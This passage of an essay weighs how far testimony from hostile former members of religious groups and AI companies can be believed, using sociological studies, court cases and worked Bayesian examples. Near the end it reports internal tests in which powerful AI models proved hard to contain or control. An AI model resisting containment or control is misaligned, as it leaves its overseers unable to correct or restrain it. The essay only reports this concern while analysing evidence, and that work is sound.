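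But he chose each group because something horrifying had come to light there. Suppose that former members accuse a hundred groups of hiding serious crimes, and that ten of the groups are guilty. In those ten cases, the accusers were nearer the truth than the defenders. A list of disasters will include those ten and omit the other ninety, where the defenders were nearer the truth. So accusers could be right about every known disaster and still usually be wrong.

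Beit-Hallahmi also did not compare the competing accounts for any of the nine groups. Readers cannot tell from the paper what critics of Heaven's Gate had alleged before its members killed themselves in 1997, or how many of those critics had ever belonged to it. His claim about detractors covers both hostile outsiders and former members. A worried neighbour who correctly suspected the worst would be evidence for that claim, but not evidence about people who leave.

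Wilson expected apostates to exaggerate their grievances, but Beit-Hallahmi wrote in his paper that the truth about these groups was even worse than their detractors had alleged. If Beit-Hallahmi was right, the accusers in these cases understated what was going on, perhaps because each had seen only part of it.

An official might also reasonably care more about the rare catastrophe than about the average accusation. Ignoring a true warning about Aum led to many deaths, and a discreet inquiry into a harmless group does much less harm. But official attention is not always discreet. The federal siege of the Branch Davidians in 1993 ended in a disastrous fire, and people still argue about how much of the blame belongs to the group and how much to the government. Acting on critics' warnings about a dangerous group can go badly even if the critics are right.

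### The same suspicion of people who stay

In 1980 the sociologist James Richardson wrote that defectors engage in "either conscious or unconscious self-serving behavior". Beit-Hallahmi remarked sarcastically that members and leaders must presumably be utterly selfless. His serious point was that they can be self-serving too, and Wilson's own remark that converts learn to give the reasons their group prefers supports it.

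If learning to tell an approved story disqualifies a witness, it disqualifies converts who stayed as well as those who left. That leaves only outsiders, who did not see the events firsthand. Anyone who would accept only the accounts of those who stayed therefore has to show how the two groups differ.

The leaver has changed his mind twice and so has more to explain, and he may have joined people who want to hear the worst. But the stayer still depends on the group, perhaps for his home and his friends, and can lose them by speaking frankly. Kent argued in 1994 that the difference favours leavers, because members of the Children of God understood everything that happened to them through their founder's theology, and only those who had left could compare that interpretation with another. This seems right about people who had no other way of describing their lives, but the second interpretation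 is not necessarily better, since a former member could exchange one doctrine that explains everything for another.

Groups also tell stories about the people who leave them. Simon Cottee, who interviewed 35 former Muslims in Britain and Canada for a 2015 book, called these stories the mirror image of the apostate's atrocity story. Groups use them to condemn the departure, explain it away and justify coercion against the person who left. Cottee found that sociologists had given them little sustained attention, though Lewis Coser had explained their function in 1956. Coser thought that a renegade blurs the line between members and outsiders, so the group has to fight him with all its might. When an organisation says that a critic was bitter or never understood the work, it would probably have said so whether or not the criticism was true.

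The scholars who judged between the two sides had loyalties too. Beit-Hallahmi quotes a confidential 1989 memo in which a sociologist, writing for himself and two colleagues, reported on meetings with the Unification Church. He had pressed its representatives on whether they and other movements might pay for an independent group to fund research, with "no strings attached", and found them less than enthusiastic. The memo suggests that these researchers saw the movements partly as allies, though it does not show that anybody falsified a finding.

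Both sides can be suspect without being equally unreliable. In 1996 the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to measure how much each side misreports. Since either side may be biased, an evaluator has reason to value agreement between people whose interests conflict. Young wanted to damage the Mormon church, while Arrington and Bitton wanted its approval, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain why they all report heavy loss of life among the handcart companies.

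### Between exclusion and belief

Some later scholars took a position between Wilson's and Beit-Hallahmi's. Lori Beaman, a sociologist and lawyer who debated Kent over polygamy among fundamentalist Mormons, wrote in 2006 that her field had long been cautious about using "ex" stories to assess religious groups. She did not want to discount these stories entirely but thought they might offer only limited insight. Kent and Swanson call this appropriately cautious and advise examining leavers' and stayers' claims equally closely.

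The limits of the insight depend on what an evaluator wants to know. In 1993 Lewis, himself a former member of a new religion, wrote to the editors of a forthcoming volume to object to Kent's chapter on the founder of the Children of God, which he had not read. He had heard that Kent relied on hostile former members, and he argued that they were an unrepresentative group. That would be a strong objection to a claim about what life in the movement was usually like, because satisfied members and people who left quietly might describe it quite differently. But an unrepresentative person can still have seen the founder do a particular thing on a particular occasion, so the objection is weak against claims of that kind.

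Kent and Swanson rest their case against Wilson on examples. They treat even a single court's acceptance of apostates' testimony as evidence against him, and they describe two lawsuits in which former members proved more accurate than current ones. They concede that critics of apostates might find lawsuits that went the other way. One good counterexample would disprove a rule that former members are never reliable. But Wilson's claim is weaker than that, because he qualified it with "readily", and someone who holds that former members are usually unreliable can accept every true story in this literature without changing his mind.

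## How much a motive to distort should lower belief

True stories from former members cannot settle the dispute, but an evaluator can ask something narrower. Once she learns that a witness has a grudge, how much less should she believe him? Bayes' rule answers this for any particular claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives it in a form that uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

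If H is the claim and E is the witness's statement, the rule in symbols is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

P(E | H) is the probability that the witness would make the statement if the claim were true. The prior odds are the odds the evaluator gave the claim before hearing the witness, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

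Suppose a former engineer says that his company skipped a required safety test. Before hearing him, an evaluator put the probability of this at 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the probability that he would say it is 0.6 if it were true, since he might not have noticed or might have kept quiet, and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so her odds should rise to 18 to 7, a probability of 0.72.

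Then she learns that the company passed him over for promotion, and estimates a 0.3 probability that he would make the accusation if it were false. The likelihood ratio drops to 2, and her belief should rise only to 0.46. His testimony now adds less than half as much to her belief as it did before she learned of the grudge, but she still has more reason to suspect the company than before he spoke.

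The 0.6 is his hit rate and the 0.3 is his false-alarm rate. His testimony is worthless only if the two are equal. Anyone who excludes such witnesses altogether, as Wilson came close to doing, assumes that the rates are equal or nearly so, unless the reason is a practical one, such as a fear that juries overrate these witnesses. The rates would be equal only if an engineer who saw the company skip the test were no more likely to say it was skipped than one who saw the company run it. That could be true of some people, but a grudge alone does not make it true.

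A grudge may well raise the hit rate too, because an aggrieved engineer is more willing than a contented colleague to go public with a true accusation. If the grudge raised his hit rate to 0.9 and his false-alarm rate to 0.3, their ratio would be 3, and the evaluator's belief should rise to 0.56.

### Speaking against interest, and paying to leave

*Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) defines bias as a preference for or against giving certain testimony. Bias can therefore make testimony more credible, because a statement that a witness would rather not make is stronger evidence than the same statement from someone with no preference.

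Suppose the accusation comes instead from a current employee who owns a lot of shares and likes her manager. She would probably keep quiet even if the company had skipped the test, so her hit rate is only 0.2. But she would hardly ever make the accusation falsely, so her false-alarm rate is 0.01. The ratio is 20, so the evaluator's belief should rise from 0.30 to 0.90. Schum and Martin point out that a reluctant witness with a poor view of events can be worth as much as an eager one with a good view.

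Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is more credible for the same reason. But critics sometimes concede a small point to look fair, which makes their larger charges more persuasive. A concession is the strongest evidence when it weakens the critic's main argument. Coxon's weakened his somewhat, though that argument was about what racing would force companies to do later.

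Economists would call Coxon's surrender of his unvested shares a costly signal, one that would cost a faker too much to be worth it. Such a signal is evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy. It supports a witness's veracity, but not his objectivity (whether he believed what he saw or what he wanted to see) or his observational sensitivity (how well he could see what happened), to use the terms that *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), a post on the blog The Secular Frontier, borrows from the evidence scholar David Schum.

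The effect of a sacrifice made in leaving therefore depends on why the evaluator distrusted the witness. Suppose the engineer's false-alarm rate of 0.3 consists of a 0.2 chance that he would lie and a 0.1 chance of an honest mistake. If he left in a way that no liar would, only the 0.1 remains, and her belief should rise from 0.46 back to 0.72. If instead the chance of a lie was 0.05 and the chance of an honest mistake was 0.25, the same sacrifice raises her belief only to 0.51. An evaluator who mainly fears reconstruction should be in this second position, and might even think that the sacrifice makes honest mistakes more likely, since the engineer now has more to justify.

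### When a second witness helps

Suppose a second engineer with a grudge makes the same accusation, also with a likelihood ratio of 2. If her account is independent of the first, the evaluator can double the odds again, and the evaluator's belief should rise from 0.46 to 0.63. If she is only repeating what the first engineer told her, it should stay at 0.46, because she would have repeated the accusation whether or not it was true.

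Treating related events as independent can do serious harm. Two of Sally Clark's sons died a few weeks after birth, and a paediatrician told her trial in England that the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this ignored the possibility that the family's genes or surroundings might have put both children at risk. The court convicted Clark of murder, and she was cleared only on a later appeal. An evaluator would make a similar error by multiplying the ratios for the accounts of two friends who had left the same team after the same quarrel.

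A model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann shows that the kind of unreliability matters a great deal. In it, a reliable witness always reports the truth, while an unreliable one ignores it and answers at random. The engineer fits this model if he has a 30% chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, makes the accusation 43% of the time. If two such witnesses are either both reliable or both unreliable, their agreement on the accusation should raise the evaluator's belief to 0.59, almost as far as agreement between two independent witnesses would. Two people answering at random would often contradict each other, so agreement suggests that these two are reliable.

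Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources usually lean the same way every time rather than erring at random. A scientist who repeats a flawed calculation will get the same result, which doesn't make that result more credible. When Claveau gave both sources the same fixed bias, the second report added nothing, which would leave the evaluator's belief at 0.46. His version seems the better fit for former colleagues who share a grievance, since people do not accuse an employer at random. Claveau also found that greater independence can sometimes weaken the support that two reports give, but only when the evaluator initially puts the chance that each source is reliable below about 0.18.

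To find out whether witnesses are independent, an evaluator has to trace where each of them got the information. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker notes in *From Unreliable Sources*, a work on intelligence analysis, that one witness can prompt another to testify without making her less independent. For example, investigators may persuade one member of a group sworn to secrecy to talk, then tell the others that he has talked but not what he said. His testimony prompts theirs, but they did not get their facts from him. So former insiders who come forward after a famous resignation can still corroborate the account of the person who resigned. An evaluator should worry more if they read the details of that account before giving their own.

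Sources can also agree without having met, because they want the same thing. Tucker writes that most of the vaguer human reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction came from the Iraqi opposition, which had an interest in making them whether or not the weapons existed. Former employees who all hope for stricter regulation might agree that a company is "reckless". Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they each said that a manager cut the same test from fourteen days to six.

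Tucker illustrates the value of such detail with the example of a seven-digit code. Two sources who say they cannot remember the code each blurt out a guess, and the guesses match. The chance of a match by luck is one in ten million. If each source had a 1% chance of half-remembering the code, one guess would leave the evaluator about 1% confident in it, but two independent matching guesses would make her about 99.9% confident.

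Each guess in the code example has some value alone, because a source who is wrong 99% of the time is still far more likely to name the right code than any particular wrong one. The example is therefore consistent with the theorems that Poston (2021) discusses in *Coherence & Confirmation*. Many philosophers take them to show that agreement doesn't help unless each report has some value alone.

Detail from a single witness is less helpful, though people often find it convincing. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories in great detail, and Tucker thinks analysts believed him partly because his stories were so elaborate. No independent witness confirmed his story, and each added detail made it less probable to begin with. Hartmann and Sprenger (2010) note in *Bayesian Epistemology* that this problem remains even when witnesses agree.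 If several of them pick the same man from a line-up of 100, they are less likely to have agreed by luck than with a line-up of two, but the man was also less likely to be the culprit at the start. A lone witness's details may be useful to an evaluator mainly because they give her something to check.

### One complaint among many leavers

The evaluator often hears from whoever chooses to come forward, rather than from people she has picked to question, and a large company has many former employees. Suppose that 200 people have left, and each has a 1% chance of falsely claiming that the company skipped the test. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. A lone complaint is therefore about what she should expect even if the company did nothing wrong.

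Five or more false complaints would appear only about 5% of the time. So five complaints are much stronger evidence than one, as long as enough people would have known about a skipped test for five of them to come forward. The people complaining must also have acted independently, which they might not have done if they discussed their complaints in a group chat of former employees.

Lawyers and statisticians have had a similar argument about DNA. In 2008 a search of 338,000 profiles turned up one man, John Puckett, whose DNA matched traces from a rape in 1972. The prosecution's expert said that such a profile occurs in about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. The defence's expert multiplied that figure by the size of the database and got roughly one in three. Critics replied that testing other people did not make Puckett more likely to match by coincidence. The search slightly strengthened the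 case against him, because it ruled those other people out.

The number of former employees who could have complained matters a great deal if the evaluator knows only that somebody did. Suppose that all five members of a testing team would have known about a skipped test, and each would report it with probability 0.2. If the company did skip the test, the chance of at least one complaint from the 200 leavers would be about 95%, compared with 87% if it did not. Hearing of a complaint should then raise her belief that the test was skipped only from 0.30 to 0.32.

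Suppose she also learns that the complaint came from the testing team. There is a 67% chance that at least one of those five would complain if the accusation were true, but only a 5% chance if it were false, so her belief should rise to 0.85. Any big company has a few angry former employees, but she should find out what job this one did before dismissing a lone complaint for that reason. Unlike a DNA mismatch, which rules a person out, the silence of the other leavers rules out very little unless they would have known about the test and spoken up.

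### What silence shows

Before he acquired a grudge, the engineer had a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If that engineer leaves, is free to speak, and does not mention the test, his silence is evidence in the company's favour. He would stay silent with probability 0.4 if the company had skipped the test and 0.9 if it had not, so the evaluator's belief that the company skipped it should fall from 0.30 to 0.16.

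Now suppose he signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term forbidding him to criticise his former employer, and would lose a lot of money by breaking it. Suppose this makes him ten times less likely to accuse the company, whether or not the accusation is true. He would then stay silent with probability 0.94 if the company had skipped the test and 0.99 if it had not. Her belief that it skipped the test should fall only to 0.29, because he would probably have stayed silent either way. A company that penalises former employees for criticising it therefore cannot cite their silence as good evidence that nothing is wrong.

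If he breaks the contract and speaks, the likelihood ratio is still 6, because the clause lowered his hit rate and his false-alarm rate in the same proportion. The ratio would be higher if the penalty deterred false accusations more than true ones. That difference in deterrence seems plausible for a calculating liar, but less so for someone who is honestly mistaken.

Schum and Martin found that a failure to produce evidence can be at least as informative as direct testimony. Suppose the evaluator asks for the log of the safety test and the company refuses. If it skipped the test, it has no log and will certainly refuse. If it ran the test, it might still refuse one time in five, to protect trade secrets. A refusal is therefore five times as likely if the company skipped the test, and her belief that it did should rise from 0.30 to 0.68. This refusal is stronger evidence than the engineer's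 accusation if he has a grudge.

Former insiders may also speak but leave out the important part. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn has modelled being "damned by faint praise", in which a mildly favourable remark lowers the listener's opinion. This makes sense if the listener assumes the speaker would have mentioned anything better. If a former head of safety praises only his colleagues' energy, and a lawyer didn't write his statement, the omission is probably some evidence that the company's safety work was poor.

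Hints need more care than assertions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he asserts, but arguably less for what he only implies. A former employee who writes "I can't discuss why I left" has not accused anyone. An evaluator with the power to release him from the contract could do so, ask him why he left, and weigh what he asserts.

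### Where the numbers come from

Every number in the engineer's case is invented, and one objection is that an evaluator's numbers would be guesses too. Nobody has measured how often engineers passed over for promotion make false accusations about safety tests. Some legal scholars make the same objection to using probability in trials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters of the method are still a minority in their field.

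Numbers can also make a confused comparison look precise. An English court convicted Barry George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, and his appeal depended on a single particle of firearm residue found in his coat pocket. An expert put the probability of finding the particle at 1 in 100 whether or not George had fired the gun. That is a likelihood ratio of one, so the particle seemed worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal in 2007. But a later study of the transcript found that the expert had kept changing which two possibilities he was comparing, so the ratio was meaningless.

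An evaluator could easily do the same with the engineer. If his accusation is false, the company may have run the test on time or a month late. An honest engineer is much more likely to say "skipped" if the test was late, so his false-alarm rate depends on which of these happened. The evaluator has to decide which alternatives to consider before she estimates that rate.

The best reply to the objection is sensitivity analysis, which means trying a range of numbers to see which of them change the conclusion. The table shows the evaluator's belief after hearing the engineer for three starting points.

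| Belief before he speaks | No grudge (ratio 6) | Grudge (ratio 2) | Worthless testimony (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Someone who gives the accusation a probability of 0.10 before hearing the engineer should think it probably false even if he has no grudge, while someone who starts at 0.50 should think it probably true even if he has one. These two people may argue about his missed promotion when their disagreement is about the company. The grudge matters to someone who starts at 0.30. If the engineer would make a true accusation with probability 0.6, this one is more likely true than not only if he would make a false one with probability below about 0.26.

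Tucker argues that an analyst does not need precise probabilities when one explanation is much more likely than the other, as when independent sources agree on an unlikely detail. An evaluator who refuses to use numbers still has to decide how much to believe the engineer, and she may do so less consistently. In Schum and Martin's experiments, people who judged a large body of evidence all at once sometimes counted repeated testimony twice or treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. They did not make these mistakes when they assessed the same evidence piece by piece.

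Two evaluators can agree that a former engineer is bitter and still disagree about whether 10% or 30% of bitter people's accusations are false. To settle that, they would need to know how often people like him turn out to be wrong, and whether contented employees are wrong less often.

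## Whether people who leave misreport more than people who stay

The obvious test is to ask people who left and people who stayed about the same events and check their answers against records. Hardly anyone has done this. Sociologists have mostly asked people who left what they now think of their old group, which is much easier to find out but doesn't show whose account is accurate.

### How many leavers are hostile

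In a study published in 1984, the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God. Given four descriptions of how they felt about having been members, two-thirds chose "wiser for the experience", 9% chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7% chose "angry". According to *Leaving Cults* (1991), a review of his later monograph, Wright also studied 45 people who had stayed, and the two groups were similar in age, sex and earlier religion. Some of those who felt wiser still thought that joining had been a mistake. Wright found the leavers through posters, newspaper advertisements and introductions from other leavers, so it is unclear how well they represent everyone who left voluntarily.

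*Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates* (Introvigne, 1999) had a better starting point, the membership records of the French branch of New Acropolis. New Acropolis is an esoteric movement that calls itself a school of philosophy, and a French parliamentary report had listed it as a cult. The branch opened its records to CESNUR, the research centre that Introvigne runs, and he sent questionnaires to all 530 core members who had stopped paying their fees between January 1986 and April 1997. The post office returned 236 questionnaires undelivered, and 120 people replied. Of those who gave an opinion of the movement, 67% called it interesting but not their way, 18% regretted leaving, and 10% called it a dangerous cult.

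Introvigne classed 11.7% of the 120 as apostates. He counted anyone who ticked certain hostile answers on the form, including people who had never criticised the movement in public, so the share of leavers who become public opponents is probably smaller. But French critics of cults regarded CESNUR as an apologist for cults, so hostile leavers may have thrown the questionnaire away. Introvigne thought their eagerness to argue with scholars might make up for this, and it might, but 410 of the 530 did not reply.

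Langone got a very different result when he surveyed 308 former members of 101 groups, whom he reached through a network for people who had left cults. *Questionnaire study preliminary report* records that 88% of them thought their group had been harmful or very harmful to most of its members. This figure isn't directly comparable with Introvigne's 10% because the questions differ, but much of the gap surely comes from where each man found his respondents. Langone warns in *Research on destructive cults* that networks critical of cults contain more people who left through deprogramming or counselling. He adds that when a group's leaders help to assemble a sample, they may choose people who will make the group look good.

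These surveys make it likely that the former members who appear in newspapers are angrier than most. But neither Wright nor Introvigne checked whether anything the angry minority said was false, or whether the contented majority could have seen what the minority described.

### Meeting the critics

The surveys' most direct evidence on bias concerns whom leavers have talked to. Trudy Solomon surveyed former members of the Unification Church in 1981 and found that those who had contact with the anti-cult movement tended to view the church more negatively. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins interprets her study as evidence that deprogrammers and therapists help leavers to reinterpret their experiences as brainwashing. In *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986), James Lewis reported the same pattern among 154 former members of controversial movements. He again found a high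 correlation between anti-cult contact and negative views in *Apostates and the Legitimation of Repression* (1989).

Ten of Introvigne's 120 respondents said that an anti-cult organisation had played a part in their decision to leave New Acropolis. Nine of the ten called the group a dangerous cult, and eight said that it had brainwashed them. Years later, Introvigne wrote that only 10.3% of "the others" had called it a cult and only 6.7% had felt brainwashed, but in 1999 he had given those percentages for the whole sample, including the ten. The 1999 figures imply that only about three of the other 107 people who answered the question called it a dangerous cult, and that nobody outside the ten alleged brainwashing. The association between anti-cult involvement and these accusations was therefore even stronger than he remembered. His mistake weakened his own case, and it shows that an honest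 person can misreport his own work.

The association is strong, but it could have arisen in two ways. Campaigners may have taught ten people with ordinary memories of New Acropolis to call it a cult, or New Acropolis may have treated the ten badly and they went looking for someone who would believe them. The figures would be the same in either case. Introvigne concedes that people with a low opinion of the movement may have been more likely to seek out its critics. To tell which happened, he would have needed to know what the ten thought before they met any campaigners, or what had happened to them in the movement.

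The way he formed the group of ten also exaggerates the association. He asked people whether an anti-cult organisation had influenced their decision to leave, so someone who had read its leaflets and found them silly would have answered no and been counted among the others. Marriage may also have played a part. Seven of the ten were married, compared with about a third of the whole sample. A worried husband or wife might have both called in the campaigners and soured the member's view of the movement, though ten people are too few to tell.

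People who left through forcible deprogramming offer a better test, because they did not go looking for critics. Marc Galanter's *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983) reports on 66 former members, most of whom still felt considerable loyalty to the church after nearly four years. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative. This is decent evidence that pressure from critics changes what former members say, but the study could not include people who returned to the church, as members usually did when deprogramming failed. The deprogrammed people in the study were therefore mostly those who had found the critics' story convincing, perhaps because it fitted what they had seen.

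Researchers disagree about how deprogramming affected people's health. In a 1987 study, Lewis and David Bromley asked 154 former members about seven symptoms, such as nightmares and amnesia. Of those who had left without counselling, 27% reported at least one symptom, compared with 76% of those who had chosen counselling and 89% of those who had been deprogrammed. A year earlier, Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and two colleagues had found the opposite among 353 former members. Those who had been deprogrammed reported less depression, guilt and insomnia than the rest. Most of the increase Lewis and Bromley found is between people who had no counselling and people who chose it, as one would expect if troubled people look for help.

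### Consistent answers and true ones

Benjamin Zablocki came closest to comparing leavers and stayers fairly. In 1996 he reported on 281 people from new religious communities, of whom 176 were still believers and 105 were apostates, and a comparison group of 109 members of non-religious communes. He wanted to know whether their accounts were reliable and valid. In social research, an account is reliable if the witness gives the same answer each time, and valid if the answer is true. A tester who always says that a safety test took six days, when it took fourteen, is giving a reliable answer that isn't valid.

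Zablocki concluded that the apostates' answers were "no less consistent" than the believers' or those of people who had never joined a new religion. This counts against the idea that apostates make up their stories as they go along. But rehearsal makes a story more consistent, so Wilson might even have expected apostates to be more consistent than believers.

Some scholars have since cited Zablocki's study as support for the validity of apostates' accounts as well, but consistent answers are only weak support for that. To test validity, he would have needed a record of what had happened in each community, and most religious communes do not record the things that former members complain about. Robert Balch, who had complained that his colleagues ignored defectors, concluded from his own fieldwork that defectors are "more trustworthy than sociologists like to believe", as quoted by Kent and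 Swanson. He had spent a lot of time with defectors, so his impression is worth something, but he did not count their mistakes.

One older study did try to detect misreporting by people who stayed. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch gave 50 current and former members of various groups a personality inventory with a "lie scale". The scale contains items about minor faults that nearly everyone has, so a person who denies them all is probably trying to look good. The 33 current members scored higher than the 17 former members.

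That result suggests that stayers give too favorable an account, at least of themselves. But these stayers had an unusual reason to do so. They had contacted the researchers because they feared deprogramming or had already been through it, and the researchers had promised to give their results to a court if necessary. People who may soon have to convince a judge of their sanity will naturally try to appear as healthy as possible. We can't tell how contented members with nothing to fear would have scored.

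### Remembering the past as worse than it was

Unlike these sociologists, psychologists can record what people think now and ask them later what they used to think. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross asked students to rate their study skills, then randomly assigned some to a course on studying and left the others on a waiting list. The course did not improve the students' grades. Afterwards, Conway and Ross asked everyone to recall their original ratings as exactly as they could. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias.

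The students had put effort into changing, and they made the change look worthwhile by remembering their starting point as worse than it was. Conway and Ross chose at random who took the course, so they could show that taking it caused the distortion. None of the surveys of former members could establish cause. Nobody in the experiment had any reason to lie, and it is the best evidence for what sociologists call reconstruction.

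A researcher who has given up a career at an AI company might likewise remember the company as more careless than she thought it at the time. But the experiment applies to anyone with a stake in believing that a change was for the better, including people who stay. An employee who has spent three years improving his company's safety testing may remember the testing he inherited as worse than it was, and so overstate the company's progress.

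Linda Levine found something similar in politics. When Ross Perot withdrew from the American presidential race in July 1992, she asked his supporters how they felt. After the November election, which Perot had re-entered and lost, she asked them to recall those feelings. Their memories had shifted to fit what they now thought of him. This happened both to supporters who had come back to Perot and to those who had moved to another candidate, so loyalty did not guarantee an accurate memory.

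These experiments concern how people remember their past ratings and feelings. Students misremembered how highly they had rated themselves, which is more like a former employee misremembering how worried she was than misremembering whether a test took place. An evaluator should therefore expect more distortion when a former insider says "I knew even then that they weren't serious" than when he says who attended a meeting.

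### What employees say at the door

People who leave ordinary jobs also change their stories. Zarandona and Camuso (1985), in *A Study of Exit Interviews*, compared the reasons employees gave for leaving a company at their exit interviews with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, and the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4% to 24%.

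Wilson would presumably have seen a grievance growing with time. A simpler explanation is that people want a good reference when they leave. Complaining about pay is safe because it insults nobody in the room, and someone who has settled into a new job risks less by saying that the old manager was a bully. Zarandona and Camuso had no independent record of how the supervisors behaved, so their figures fit both explanations. The second seems more likely for many of these people, since employees who were being tactful at first would be expected to change their answers in this way.

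An early statement is not always better evidence than a later one, because the writer may have had a reason to be polite, as in a farewell note to the whole company. Suppose a safety researcher publicly and warmly thanks an AI company when she leaves, then criticises it harshly a year later. The company may cite the thanks as proof that she has changed her story. She may have changed it, or she may have withheld her criticism until her shares vested.

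Economists have studied a related question on a much larger scale, using anonymous reviews that employees post online. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies whose ratings had improved later had higher stock returns than companies whose ratings had fallen. The effect came mainly from reviews by current employees, and it was stronger for employees who worked in the state where the company had its headquarters.

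Green and colleagues looked at changes in ratings, which a steady bias would not affect, so former employees could be bitter and still be informative. If they always gave one star too few, a fall from four stars to three would show up as a fall from three to two, and an investor could learn just as much from it. Former employees' reviews might be less useful because their bitterness varies from month to month, or because the reviews are out of date. Someone who left last spring can describe the company accurately as it was then, but investors may already know about that.

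Another analysis of reviews on the website Glassdoor found that companies with *declining* employee satisfaction did better, so the basic result is in some doubt. Share prices are also a poor test of claims about safety. A company that skips a safety test may release its product sooner and please its investors, so its share price may rise even if an employee's complaint about the test was correct.

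Huang, Li and Markov (2019) found in *What Do Employees Know?* that employees' views of their company's prospects predicted bad news more strongly than good news. The study did not compare people who leave with people who stay, but it suggests that outsiders should not dismiss pessimistic employees as complainers.

### What current staff at AI companies say

Many people who still work at AI companies share the complaint of those who left, which suggests that leaving does not create it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem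 could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

The people who wanted training to stop had reached roughly the position that Jacob Coxon took when he resigned in September, but they had not resigned, so they had no departure to justify. Many probably owned shares that would lose value if the company could not sell its best models, which gave them some reason to believe the opposite. The companies did not dismiss the worry either. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

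Korbak, Wang and Balesni state in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, presumably the industry-wide letter of July 2026. The three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI, but a signature count is easy to check, and they had little to gain by misstating it. Signing where one's employer can see it takes more nerve than talking to a reporter, so 394 is a substantial number.

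Neither source gives a proportion, so "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or two-thirds. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, current staff are more worried than their public statements suggest. But this claim also comes from former insiders, and the colleagues it describes are the ones who could confirm it.

The petition also doesn't necessarily support former insiders' claims about particular companies. Someone can sign a call for slower development because she thinks her own company is careful and its competitors are not. Her signature then doesn't support a former colleague's claim that the company cut a test short. The Axios report is more helpful here because it concerns how particular models behaved in particular tests, which an auditor with access to the models could repeat.

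People who leave and people who stay may also make the same mistake. If one of those tests makes models look more dangerous than they are, it will have misled everybody who relied on it, whether or not they later resigned. Ideas also pass directly between the two groups. Korbak and colleagues mention that Jasmine Wang, one of the three, coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. So when 394 current employees and a dismissed researcher all say that AI development needs pacing, their statements are not all independent evidence.

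The agreement therefore counts against the idea that people who leave invent their warnings to excuse their departure. It counts much less against Hamiel's suspicion that insiders reinforce one another's fears. To test his suspicion, an evaluator would want the opinion of someone competent who has seen the same models but is outside the insiders' social and professional circles.

### The size of the bias

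The research gives some support to Wilson's view about the direction of leavers' bias. People revise their accounts of the past to suit their present, and leavers who have gone through deprogramming are more hostile than other leavers. But stayers show signs of bias too. They may flatter their group when they have something to fear, and may hold back criticism while they still need a reference. Nobody has shown that leavers' errors are larger or more frequent than stayers'.

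No one has measured how often leavers with a grudge make false accusations, which is the figure an evaluator most needs. The surveys of religious leavers cannot provide it because they recorded opinions without checking facts. The memory experiments did check facts, but only about study skills and feelings.

A suitable study would be fairly easy to design. Employees of AI companies sometimes file safety concerns internally, and the companies keep logs of their tests. A researcher could compare the concerns people filed before they left with what they said afterwards, and check both against the logs. She could then do the same for people who stayed. The obstacle is access to these records, which would require the companies' permission or a regulator with the power to obtain them without it.

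## How courts and regulators test hostile former insiders

Courts can order people to produce records, and an English judge once used that power in a long comparison of people who had left a religious movement and people who had stayed. In 1992 a grandmother asked the High Court for custody of her daughter's infant son because the daughter belonged to the Family, formerly called the Children of God. CESNUR's *The Family Custody Case Proceedings in England (1992)*, an account favourable to the group, notes that the grandmother never called her daughter an unfit mother. The case therefore depended on what the Family was like, and especially on whether adults in it had sexually abused children.

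Lord Justice Ward sat for 75 days and received 10,000 pages of evidence. His judgment was 295 pages long, according to *Judgment of Lord Justice Ward* (2019), a copy of an entry in a wiki critical of the movement. The wiki entry dates the judgment to May 1995 and its publication to October, while CESNUR dates the ruling to November.

Bryan Wilson had written the previous December that courts could not readily rely on apostates, and Ward began with a similar worry. In passages that Kent and Swanson reproduce, he accepted expert evidence that most former members looked back "more in sorrow than in anger". But a vocal minority was deeply hostile, and anti-cult organisations had helped the grandmother gather her evidence. Ward feared that these witnesses would exaggerate, and that they had heard one another's stories and would present hearsay as personal experience.

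### The former members Ward believed

The judgment identifies most witnesses by initials. MB was a granddaughter of the Family's founder, David Berg, and Ward thought her evidence needed more scrutiny than anyone else's. Her aunt was campaigning to destroy the group, and MB had an uncertain psychiatric history. She was accused in court of telling ever more outrageous stories to get on television chat shows.

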